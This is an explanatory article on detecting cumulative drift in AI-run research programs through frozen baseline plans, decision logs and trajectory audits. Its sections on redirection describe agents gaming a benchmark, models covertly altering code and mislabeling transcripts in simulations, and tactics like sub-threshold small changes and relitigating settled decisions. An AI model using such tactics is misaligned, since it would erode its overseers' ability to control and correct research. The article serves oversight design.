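# Pre-committed research plans and decision logs for detecting cumulative drift

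## How an AI researcher could slowly redirect a research program

Pre-committed research plans and decision logs are a proposed safeguard for research that AI systems carry out under human oversight. A research program is a series of connected studies that serve a stated aim over weeks or years. In that time, an AI researcher (an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets research with some independence) may suggest hundreds of changes, such as a different dataset, a narrower question or a cheaper measure. The overseer (the person or body who approves or refuses the changes) can find each change reasonable and still end up with a program that no longer serves its aim. Under the safeguard, the overseer fixes the plan before work starts, records each decision, and periodically compares the program with the original plan instead of with a recent version.

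### What AI systems already do in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Automated alignment research hands some or all of that work to AI systems. A much-cited demonstration came in April 2026 from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves, and it has a convenient score, the "performance gap recovered":

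score = (strong model after training − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

A method scores 0 if it leaves the strong model no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as training on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 cumulative agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

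These results have limits. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics (0.94) but less well to coding (0.47), and a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with production infrastructure gave no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also gamed the task. One noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

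In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner turned to ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents working in parallel retrained a small open model to raise its score on public benchmarks. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because the humans could not revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

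A less prominent result from the same study matters more for oversight. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did not clearly perform better or worse than agents that chose their own direction. Humans had still picked the failures and built the benchmarks, but within those limits human direction seemed dispensable. A laboratory in a hurry will notice that it could let the agents choose the direction themselves.

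### From doing the work to approving it

The August agents produced 1,601 methods, far too many to check by rerunning them. So Chen and colleagues made each agent write a "mini-paper" before training began, setting out the method's motivation, objective, data and configuration, but no results. The software froze this text, and an AI monitor compared it with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially. This is a small version of the safeguard described above. However, it checks each method only against its own description, so every method in a long series could pass while the series as a whole drifted.

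The same pressure exists across whole companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the human role as narrowing toward reviewing code and choosing which experiments are worth running, and warns that review becomes the bottleneck once people cannot read as fast as Claude writes. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected the public figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research. By August 2026 Claude was "leading" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. As part of safety monitoring, Anthropic's staff read about 50 agent transcripts a week, out of a total that Pistillo and colleagues put at 50 to 100 million. This suggests how little of the underlying work a person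 sees, though it does not measure how carefully anyone reads research proposals.

So far, people have made the larger decisions. *rTaste* (2026), a study of research judgment in AI agents, cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. *Atria Dawn* (2026) covers 769 task records from the building of one language model and reports that agents frequently proposed methods and carried out revisions, while humans made most of the final decisions.

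An overseer in this position mostly sees a proposal and a summary, and an agent may well have written both. Judging proposals is also hard. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, counts evaluating research ideas among the tasks whose results are hard to verify. Its benchmark uses 92 comparisons between AI safety research proposals to measure how well AI models can identify the ones that experienced researchers prefer. An overseer who hands the choice to another model still has to decide whether to trust that model's judgment.

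### Errors that accumulate without sabotage

None of this requires an AI system with bad intentions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that even without deliberate sabotage, automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong conclusions about safety.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks from "fuzzy" ones. Experts can agree on whether a crisp task has been done correctly, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criterion of success, and human judgment is systematically flawed on some of them. Steering a body of research is one of these, they argue, because someone has to judge which directions deserve effort and whether the whole is broad enough. Developers train agents partly on human approval. When approval and correctness differ, training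 removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that humans don't, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

The errors then combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that a new model is safe, which all depend on one unrecognized assumption. If, for illustration, each paper had an independent one-in-five chance of being misleading, all ten would mislead about one time in ten million, but if all ten depended on a single assumption with a one-in-five chance of being false, they would all mislead one time in five. A reviewer who reads the papers separately cannot tell these cases apart. A similar problem arises over time once agents design their own measures of success, because a flaw in one measure affects every later study that optimizes for it.

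In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can count on this, because the release of an unsafe system might be what exposes them.

This is an argument, not an experimental finding, and how far it reaches depends on how much alignment research is hard to supervise. Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, arguing that much alignment work resembles ordinary empirical science, which people have a fairly good record of judging, and that the trouble lies with conceptual questions that experiments cannot settle. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that their study used an objective benchmark to determine whether a fix worked. Both points seem right for individual experiments, but there is no benchmark for choosing what a program should study next, which is where a slow change of direction would occur.

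### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith also distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation, which helps classify the proposed audit. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read it and check its claims, which is output-focused, or ask about the authors' reputation and the peer review, which is process-focused. In practice people mix the two. An employer's code review may catch accidental bugs but miss the ones an employee has hidden on purpose, and this can be good enough if the employer has solid grounds for thinking that the employee is not hiding any. Such grounds are harder to get for AI systems, and they matter more as the output gets harder to judge.

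Per-change review judges each proposed change on its own, against the state of the program just before it. It mostly examines outputs, and each output is very small. A trajectory audit examines a much larger output by comparing the program's whole course with the original plan and the record of decisions. The record also provides some evidence about process by showing who proposed what, when, and for what stated reason.

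A decision log reveals little about an AI researcher's motives. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) observes that the beliefs that guide an agent's choices rarely enter the decision record. An auditor should therefore treat the researcher's recorded reasons as claims to check.

### Three sources of redirection

The most alarming source of drift is a strategic AI, one that covertly pursues its own objective. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that such a system could steer a company toward the model designs hardest to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. It would have good reason to keep each step small. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report simulations in which frontier models covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. That a model would carry out a patient campaign over months is an extrapolation from these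 results.

An AI researcher with a mild but consistent preference could redirect a program without planning to, by leaning the same way whenever two options are close. In October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested how such a lean affects the people in charge. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code, a programming agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory program. Each analyst made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives one example, whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

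The researchers had randomly assigned each agent a favored option without telling the analysts. The agent could argue for that option but could not misrepresent the data. Analysts chose the favored option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Of the analysts who had already stated a different view, 60% switched. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from.

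These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences and because following a sensible argument for a defensible option is not a mistake. The influence on the final recommendation was also weaker. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a one-tailed p-value of 0.069 for it in the main analysis, which does not meet the usual threshold for significance. Still, the daily work of a research program consists of method choices, and biases in a constant direction add up, whereas random errors would partly cancel.

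A separate question is whether agents have such biases when no experimenter supplies them. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents tended to choose analyses that fitted their prior beliefs, but the experimenters had assigned those beliefs too. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* comes closer to testing biases that agents have on their own. It kept the numbers identical and changed only the subject they were supposedly about, and some agents used the evidence selectively until it supported the conclusion their priors favored.

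Ordinary error and convenience are perhaps the most common sources of drift. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), an automated research loop without outside direction tends to settle into local refinements of whatever currently works best. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in April. Their agents quickly crowded into a few approaches when they were not assigned different starting points. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists "instruction drift" among the causes of failure, in which agents lost track of their instructions as the software compressed their working context. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) illustrates the possible result with an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and, through locally reasonable steps, ends up working on prompt-engineering benchmarks.

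An overseer needs to know why a research program drifted in order to fix the cause, but an auditor can establish that it drifted without knowing why. If a study of theory has become a study of prompts, the program has drifted whatever the reason. The cause does affect how far to trust the evidence, because an AI that redirects the program strategically has a motive to slant the record that a careless AI lacks.

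### The audit in outline

The remaining terms have fairly exact meanings:

- The baseline plan is the plan as the overseer froze it before work began, kept unchanged for later comparison.
- The decision log is a dated record of each decision, with the proposer, the reasons and the approver.
- Cumulative drift is a large change of aim or method that builds up from small changes and that nobody ever approved as a whole.
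- Adaptation is a change of plan that still serves the original aim and that informed overseers would endorse as a whole.

The size of a change to a research program may not show whether it is drift or adaptation. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* makes a similar distinction between reformulating a question because the evidence shows it is ill-posed and reformulating it to match wherever the search is going.

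The audit begins before the first experiment, when the overseer freezes the baseline plan. As the work proceeds, the log records every decision, including those that reverse earlier ones. At set intervals, an auditor compares the current program with the baseline plan and traces each difference to the log entries that produced it. The overseer then judges the differences as a whole, and either endorses them as an adaptation and openly amends the plan or sends the program back toward its aim. In the prompt-engineering example, each log entry might look sensible on its own, but the overseer would still have to ask whether they would have approved a prompt-engineering project in the first place.

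## Why reviewing each change separately can miss the total

In the prompt-engineering example, the overseer approved every step toward a project that they might have refused if it had been proposed all at once. Per-change review allows this even when the overseer is attentive and the AI researcher is honest.

### Small steps from a moving reference point

Suppose a reviewer questions any change larger than a threshold t and approves everything else. After n changes within the threshold, the program can be as far as n × t from where it started. The total drift has no upper limit because the rule doesn't restrict the number of changes.

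A program might give 60% of its computing power to question A, the question it exists to answer. The reviewers query any request to shift more than 5 percentage points. The AI researcher asks to move 2 points from question A to a promising side question, and the reviewers agree. After twenty such shifts, question A's share has dropped 40 points, to 20%, even though each request was well below the threshold.

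| Approved shifts | Compute for question A | Change since the last approval | Change since the baseline plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 56% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 54% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 40% | 2 points | 20 points |
| 20 | 20% | 2 points | 40 points |

Reviewers who look at the third column see the same number every time. If they applied the same 5-point rule to the fourth column, they would query the third request, when question A was about to fall to 54%. Only the reference point differs between the two cases, because under per-change review it moves with every approval.

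This is why greater care doesn't solve the problem. A stricter reviewer might query anything above 1 point, but forty shifts of 1 point have the same effect as twenty shifts of 2, and an AI researcher can produce more requests with little effort. The stricter rule also makes the reviewer query many trivial changes. Rejecting half of the requests at random would only double the number needed, to about forty. Measuring each shift as a proportion of question A's current share barely helps either. Five points out of 60 is about 8.3%, and the first 2-point request to exceed that proportion is the twentieth.

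Reviewing each request more closely may not help, because each one may be sound. All twenty times, spending 2% of the compute on a promising side question could be better than leaving the allocation unchanged. But nobody has asked the reviewers whether question A should get a fifth of the compute.

Comparing the plan with a fixed baseline does limit the total. If reviewers query anything that would leave question A more than 5 points from its original share, unqueried changes can never add up to more than 5 points. But if an overseer re-baselined every quarter, replacing the baseline plan with the current one, each quarter would allow another 5 points of unqueried change, and question A could still fall from 60% to 20% in two years.

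The formula n × t gives the worst case, in which every change points the same way. If each of the twenty shifts had been equally likely to add or remove 2 points, the typical distance from the plan would have been about 9 points (2 × √20) instead of 40. Large drift therefore requires changes that favor one direction fairly consistently, and with enough logged changes a statistical test can help show whether they did. The experiment with the fictional farming cooperative suggests that reviewers could miss such a pattern.

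Changes can also cause problems in combination even when their total is small. In an analogous case from software, Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, used Claude agents to check the written instructions for a system of seven AI agents, about 7,150 lines in eight files. Over nine rounds, the Claude agents found 51 inconsistencies, 14 of which involved more than one file. A reviewer who reads one file at a time cannot find a contradiction between two files. The early rounds mostly checked files one at a time, and later rounds loaded related files together.

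Calboreanu's case study covered a single system and did not test whether one thorough reading of all the files would have found the same problems. Files are also not quite the same as changes over time, but two approved changes can likewise each be fine alone and contradict each other. The other 37 inconsistencies each lay within one file, which is a good reason to keep per-change review and add the trajectory audit to it.

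### Asking again until the answer is yes

An AI researcher can also move a program by returning to questions that the overseer has already settled. Relitigation means reopening a settled decision, possibly several times, without decisive new evidence. Suppose the overseer has decided to keep an expensive but accurate measure, and each attempt to reopen the decision succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts. The decision survives one attempt with probability 1 − p, so the probability that it survives k attempts is

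(1 − p)^k

If each of ten attempts has a one-in-ten chance of overturning the decision (p = 0.1, k = 10), the chance that the decision survives all of them is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. It will therefore be overturned about 65% of the time. Seven attempts are enough to make a reversal more likely than not, and 22 bring the chance to 90%.

The overseer has to refuse every time, because one approval is enough for the AI researcher if nobody reopens the question afterwards. A firmer overseer lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds, but the AI researcher can make up for this by trying more often. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% over ten attempts and 64% over fifty.

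Independence is a strong assumption. It fits best when a different reviewer handles each request, or when the reviewer is an AI model with no memory of earlier reviews. It fits worst when an overseer remembers the last discussion and always gives the same argument the same answer. In that case, if the first attempt fails, the next nine will too, so the chance of reversal stays at 10%.

Real cases probably lie somewhere between, partly because some decisions are weaker than others. If each attempt has a 50% chance of overturning one particular decision in five, and the other four can't be overturned, the average chance of success on a first attempt is still 10%. But after ten attempts, only about 20% of the decisions have been overturned, not 65%. More generally, if p varies between decisions, putting the average p into the formula overstates the risk.

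Attempts can also influence each other. An AI researcher might learn from each refusal which objections to answer next time. If this raised its chance of success by 2 points per attempt, from 10% on the first to 28% on the tenth, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If the overseer instead became more skeptical, so that the chance halved with every attempt, the overall chance of at least one success would level off at about 19%. The 65% figure illustrates how quickly small chances accumulate and is not a forecast for any real laboratory.

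Some reopenings are justified. If an experiment shows that the expensive measure doesn't track what it is supposed to, the overseer should drop it, and it would be worrying if such requests usually failed. But if nobody has learned anything new since the decision, the same information should lead to the same answer, and p should be close to zero. If an auditor finds that repeating a request without new evidence often succeeds, that is evidence about the overseer's reliability as well as the AI researcher's behavior.

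Requiring new evidence to reopen a decision is sensible, but repeated experiments can produce misleading evidence by chance. Suppose the cheap measure is no better than the expensive one, and an AI researcher runs ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of wrongly favoring the cheap one. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An overseer who sees only that comparison seems to have a good reason to change course, but needs to know about the other nine to judge it fairly.

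### Do people overlook gradual change?

Both calculations assume the reviewer follows a simple rule. A person might remember that question A once had most of the compute, or lose patience after the fourth request to drop the same measure. Whether people notice gradual change has to be tested, and a study that seemed very well suited to the question has not held up.

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) describes four laboratory experiments in which people checked other people's estimates. In the first, 76 participants saw a series of photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount underneath. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate within 10%. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved. The computer checked one decision in ten, and participants lost $5 if they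 had approved an estimate that was too far off.

For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round as the jump. Both groups then saw identical estimates for the last six rounds. Participants who saw the gradual rise approved 52% of these inflated estimates, compared with 24% in the other group.

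A second experiment, with 74 people, tested whether the gradual rise had changed what people believed. After twelve rounds of reviewing, participants made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. The average estimate for the jars was $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the other group. Taken at face value, this suggests that the gradual rise had shifted the reviewers' own beliefs, though not nearly as far as $14.

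These numbers now provide almost no support for the claim. Bazerman, one of the paper's two authors, wrote in a statement dated February 2025 that he had lost faith in its claims and no longer stood by them. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result, though a failed replication doesn't prove that there is no effect. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data, so he has no data with which to reproduce the results.

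Evidence from accounting is mixed. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, asked auditors to evaluate financial executives' reporting decisions, with and without a slippery slope of earlier minor indiscretions. The earlier indiscretions made no difference to the auditors' assessments, but the auditors did see a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone.

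The auditors were no more lenient when misconduct had built up slowly, which on one reading counts against the idea that a gradual approach lulls reviewers. But they were also no more suspicious, and a series of small indiscretions is arguably something an auditor should worry about. The cue they did respond to was a poor one. In a companion study by Rose and colleagues, executives were willing to misreport earnings under a chief financial officer who was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, and a negative tone did not ease the step from minor indiscretions to misreporting. The auditors were therefore suspicious of the wrong thing, which is an argument for giving reviewers a record of what changed instead of relying on their impression of the people involved.

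Research on vision shows that people can miss a gradual change. In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) showed people 20-second videos of a cartoon scene in which a large central object changed color over 16 seconds. Participants knew to look for changes, but in the main experiment (923 usable responses) they reported only 12% of the slow color changes, compared with 44% of the quick changes added to the same videos.

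Nobody had noticed the slow change from yellow to orange in three of the videos, but nearly 80% of a new group noticed the same change when it happened quickly, so the colors were different enough to tell apart. Repetition did not make people more alert. Frey and colleagues showed 82 people five videos each and asked after every video what had changed. Only three people ever reported a slow change, and none reported a second one. When the researchers removed the quick changes, in case these had distracted people, another group still missed about 98% of the slow ones.

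Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) looked into the reason in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*. They covered the picture when the video ended, then asked people whether a test color matched the last color shown. In one experiment, they classified 96.6% of 417 people as blind to the change. With a plain cover, which leaves very recent visual memory intact, people accepted the final color as a match more often than the initial one. With a busy picture as the cover, which disrupts that memory, people accepted both about equally often, although they still tended to reject a completely different color.

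Frey and colleagues infer that people had a precise but fragile memory of the latest state and a more durable memory too coarse to distinguish the beginning from the end, so comparing the two memories would not have revealed the change. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the blindness itself, because the difference between the two kinds of cover was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second.

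An overseer who knows last month's allocation exactly but remembers the original plan only roughly is in a partly similar position. People miss a slow color change because no single moment draws their attention, but an overseer receives every change to a research program as a separate request and may have days to think about it. They know they have approved twenty changes, but they may not have a running total. The findings about memory are more relevant to this problem than the failure to notice slow changes. A written baseline plan would supply the details of the original that the overseer doesn't remember.

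### Persuading the overseer

An overseer may also notice a change and approve it because the AI researcher argued well. The best direct test so far suggests that slow, covert influence is not an especially effective way to change people's minds. If it were, a patient AI researcher would have a large advantage.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. The single open conversation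 moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This weakens one version of the worry, in which an AI researcher slowly changes what the overseer believes the program is for. The evidence is limited, though, because the covert chatbot argued only when the subject arose naturally, and people may hold political views more firmly than views about research methods. In any case, cumulative drift doesn't require the overseer to change their mind about anything important. In the compute example, the reviewers could believe throughout that question A was the most important one and still find each of the twenty small requests reasonable. The AI researcher could argue for each request openly.

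AI systems are now very good at open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In the studies of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Debaters who spent two four-hour sessions studying what the AI would have written in their place narrowed the gap but did not close it.

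The advantage seems to come from volume. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across the experimental conditions, those with more claims were more persuasive. Accuracy mattered much less. Participants largely could not tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

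This is uncomfortable for anyone who approves research on the strength of long, well-referenced proposals. A page limit may not help, because the evidence on length is not entirely consistent. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, cut the AI's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably weakening the effect. This is possibly because the shorter conversations still contained about two-thirds as many claims, whereas the human-speed limit in the other study left only about a third. If so, an overseer would do better to limit the number of claims in a proposal, and check them, than to limit its length.

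Warning the overseer may not be enough either. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them still showed a 9.1-point fall in belief. Compared with the standard conversation, the estimated effect of the warning ranged from about 6 points less persuasion to about 2 points more, so a modest benefit is possible.

How much of this carries over to ordinary life is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies but that there is no sign of this elsewhere, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves note that a sustained text conversation, 14 minutes at the median, is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Velez and colleagues add that a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. These are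 good reasons to expect less effect on elections, but much weaker reasons to feel reassured about research oversight, because an overseer's job is to read the AI researcher's arguments.

Expertise probably gives the overseer some protection, but perhaps not much. The participants in these studies were members of the public, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among those who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

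The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading makes a single conversation much less important for political opinion. It makes less difference in a research program, where an approval takes effect at once and stays in force after the overseer's enthusiasm has gone. The next request then starts from the changed program.

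### Which parts of the case rest on arithmetic

The compute example depends on three conditions: each change stays below the threshold, most changes point the same way, and the reviewer measures each change from the last approved state. If all three hold, drift can grow without limit, whatever research finds about human attention. An automated monitor that sees only the latest change meets the third condition by design. The monitor that Chen and colleagues used on the agents' mini-papers had this limitation, and using a perfect model would not have removed it.

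For human overseers, the third condition depends on psychology, and the evidence is thin. One author of the study that tested it most directly no longer supports that study, the auditors' behavior can be explained in two ways, and the solid results on slow change are about colors on a screen. So it is not established that overseers cannot notice gradual drift, or that small steps make them more willing to accept a bad outcome. Some overseers will remember the original 60% and object at the third request.

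The argument for comparing a program with its baseline plan still holds despite this uncertainty, because it assumes only that some overseers will sometimes lose track. The uncertainty weakens the relitigation argument more. Its formula is correct, but the size of the risk can't be calculated without knowing how often overseers give in to a repeated request and how far their answers depend on one another.

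## Writing a plan that later work can be checked against

A trajectory audit needs a record of what the overseer originally agreed to. Science already has a method for producing one, called preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Medicine adopted it early, and ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries. Psychology and economics adopted it later, in response to the replication crisis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 project that repeated published studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the replications' effects were about half as large.

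Attention then turned from fraud to the ordinary freedom researchers have in analyzing data. Someone who can decide afterwards which participants to exclude, when to stop and which outcome to report can often find a significant result by trying enough combinations (p-hacking). They may then present it as their original prediction (HARKing, or "hypothesizing after results are known"). *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, whose findings on plate size and overeating shaped public policy. Investigators later found that the lab had frequently sliced and reanalyzed its data until effects appeared, and journals retracted eighteen of its papers.

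Preregistration still allows exploration, but researchers have to label it so that readers can tell a planned test from a lucky find. Thomas and colleagues stress that this protection depends on writing the plan before the data exist. That is a problem for research on AI models, because anyone can run an experiment on a released model, look at the result and then write the plan. Vaccaro responds to the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments increase the need for a commitment because they make it easier to search for a favorable result.

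### From one experiment to a whole program

The plan for a single experiment can settle nearly everything in advance, but a research program is harder to plan because the second study usually depends on what the first one finds. Chambers (2021) lists this among the known limitations of Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. In the standard model, one plan leads to one paper, which suits long programs badly. Peer Community In (2020), a peer-review initiative, offers a "programmatic" version in which one plan can lead to several articles. Reviewers for PCI Registered Reports then judge whether each component is substantial enough to stand alone.

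This works if the researchers already know what the components are. An overseer starting a multi-year program can't list its studies in advance, so the baseline plan has to specify what the studies are for and how to choose between them. The table sketches such a plan for an imaginary program in which question A starts with 60% of the compute, as in the earlier example.

| Part of the plan | Example entry | How it may change |
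|---|---|---|
| Aim and reason | Find out whether tests for deception work on models that can recognize a test, because the laboratory relies on these tests when it decides what to release | Only after a review of the whole program |
| Ranked questions | A: Does detection get worse when a model recognizes the test? B: Which cues give the test away? | Only after a review of the whole program |
| Methods | Three named models, fixed prompts, and experts who read 200 random transcripts per study | By amendment, before the affected run |
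| Shares of compute and staff | Compute: A 60%, B 25%, unplanned work 15%. Staff: one full-time person on A | Freely within 5 points of the original shares, otherwise by amendment |
| Measure of success | Share of deceptive transcripts that the tests catch, with the experts' reading as the standard | By amendment, and the next three studies report both measures |
| Stopping rule | End question B after three studies in a row with effects below 2 points | By amendment, before the results of the third study |
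| Conditions for change | The entries in this column | Only after a review of the whole program |

An amendment is a dated, approved change to the plan that leaves the earlier version readable. The last row is there because an AI researcher could otherwise easily loosen the conditions for change instead of breaking them.

The reason for the aim matters as much as the aim itself. A program could keep the words "tests for deception" in its title while studying models that nobody intends to release, and an auditor could notice this by checking the work against the stated reason. Without the ranking, an auditor couldn't tell whether moving resources from A to B demoted a higher priority. The plan includes staff as well as compute shares because compute alone could miss a shift in human attention.

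A good measure of success leaves little to argue about afterwards. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a pilot passes only if its main effect exceeds the baseline noise by at least three standard deviations, across at least three random seeds where seeds apply.

### A vague clause and a checkable one

Suppose the plan for this program contained the following clause:

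> The program will prioritize question A and move resources to other promising directions as results warrant.

All twenty shifts in the earlier compute example comply with it, including the last one, which leaves question A with 20%. An auditor could object that this isn't what "prioritize" means, but the AI researcher could answer that the results warranted it, and the text would not settle the matter. A checkable version might read:

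> In each calendar month, at least 55% of GPU-hours go to question A. An experiment counts toward question A only if whoever runs it first writes in its record which result would change the answer. Going below 55% requires the overseer's written approval in advance, and the request must include the original share of 60%.

The third shift, to 54%, now breaches the plan. The rewrite specifies a quantity, a period, a limit and a person who decides, and it still states the original share. The second sentence prevents the AI researcher from meeting the quota by relabeling side projects as work on question A.

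Thomas and colleagues had to specify in their plan which future AI models would qualify for a test. They recommend criteria precise enough for a third party to decide whether any new release qualifies. The same standard can apply to the clauses in a whole program's plan, so that two auditors who have never spoken to the team should agree on whether a clause has been kept.

However, requiring precise criteria can lead a model to invent them. *Research-Native by Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AFS, IdeaHorizon's platform for AI research agents. An early version required a numeric threshold for every hypothesis. Given a historical topic with nothing to measure, the model made up a rule that a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. AFS now requires a stated source for each threshold, and any threshold without one must be replaced with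 a qualitative condition. Overseers could ask for the same in research plans.

### Making the aim harder to change than the daily work

The right-hand column of the table describes a layered plan. The aim is hard to change, and the methods are easier to change. The plan leaves out daily tasks such as debugging or choosing a batch size, so the AI researcher can change those freely.

A program's plan needs layers. If changing any detail required an amendment, the overseer would face hundreds of requests and would probably start approving them out of habit. But a plan that fixed only the aim would give an auditor little to compare the work against, and the auditor would end up arguing about what the aim meant.

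US federal grants already work roughly like this. The eCFR's *Revision of budget and program plans* requires recipients to report deviations from the approved budget, scope or objectives. LSU's *Prior Approvals & Revision of Budget Plans*, a university guide to the rules, lists changes that need the sponsor's approval, including a new objective, new key staff, or a 25% cut in the lead researcher's time on the project. Many agencies waive approval for lesser changes, such as a single extension of up to 12 months at no extra cost.

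Another set of award terms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires recipients of awards above a certain size to get prior approval for transfers between budget categories once the cumulative amount exceeds 10% of the approved budget. Under that rule, the sixth 2-point shift in the compute example would trigger a review, because the total would reach 12 points.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* applies layers to an AI system that studies how four-legged robots navigate among obstacles. The designers pinned the robot's sensors and walking controller, the density of obstacles in training, and the entire scoring procedure. They left the training method, rewards, settings and any new analysis tools free. A code-reviewing agent checks each experiment against the pinned list before launch, and a later audit of all 22 lines of experiments found no violations.

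Drift can still accumulate in a layered plan, because many small free choices can add up to a change of method. This is one reason to put ranked questions and resource shares in the middle of the plan, where they show the combined effect of those choices. People will also disagree about which layer a change belongs to. It seems safest for the plan to assign doubtful cases to the stricter layer, because otherwise an AI researcher could avoid review by describing a new method as a routine adjustment.

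### Freezing the plan

A baseline plan is only useful if an auditor can be sure that nobody has edited it since. A strong freeze has four steps:

1. The overseer saves the final text with the date and time.
2. Software computes a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the contents of the file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters, and changing one comma in the plan gives a completely different string.
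3. The overseer deposits the plan with an outside body that neither the team nor the AI researcher controls, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted. If the plan is confidential, depositing the hash is enough.
4. Before each run, software recomputes the hash and stops if it doesn't match.

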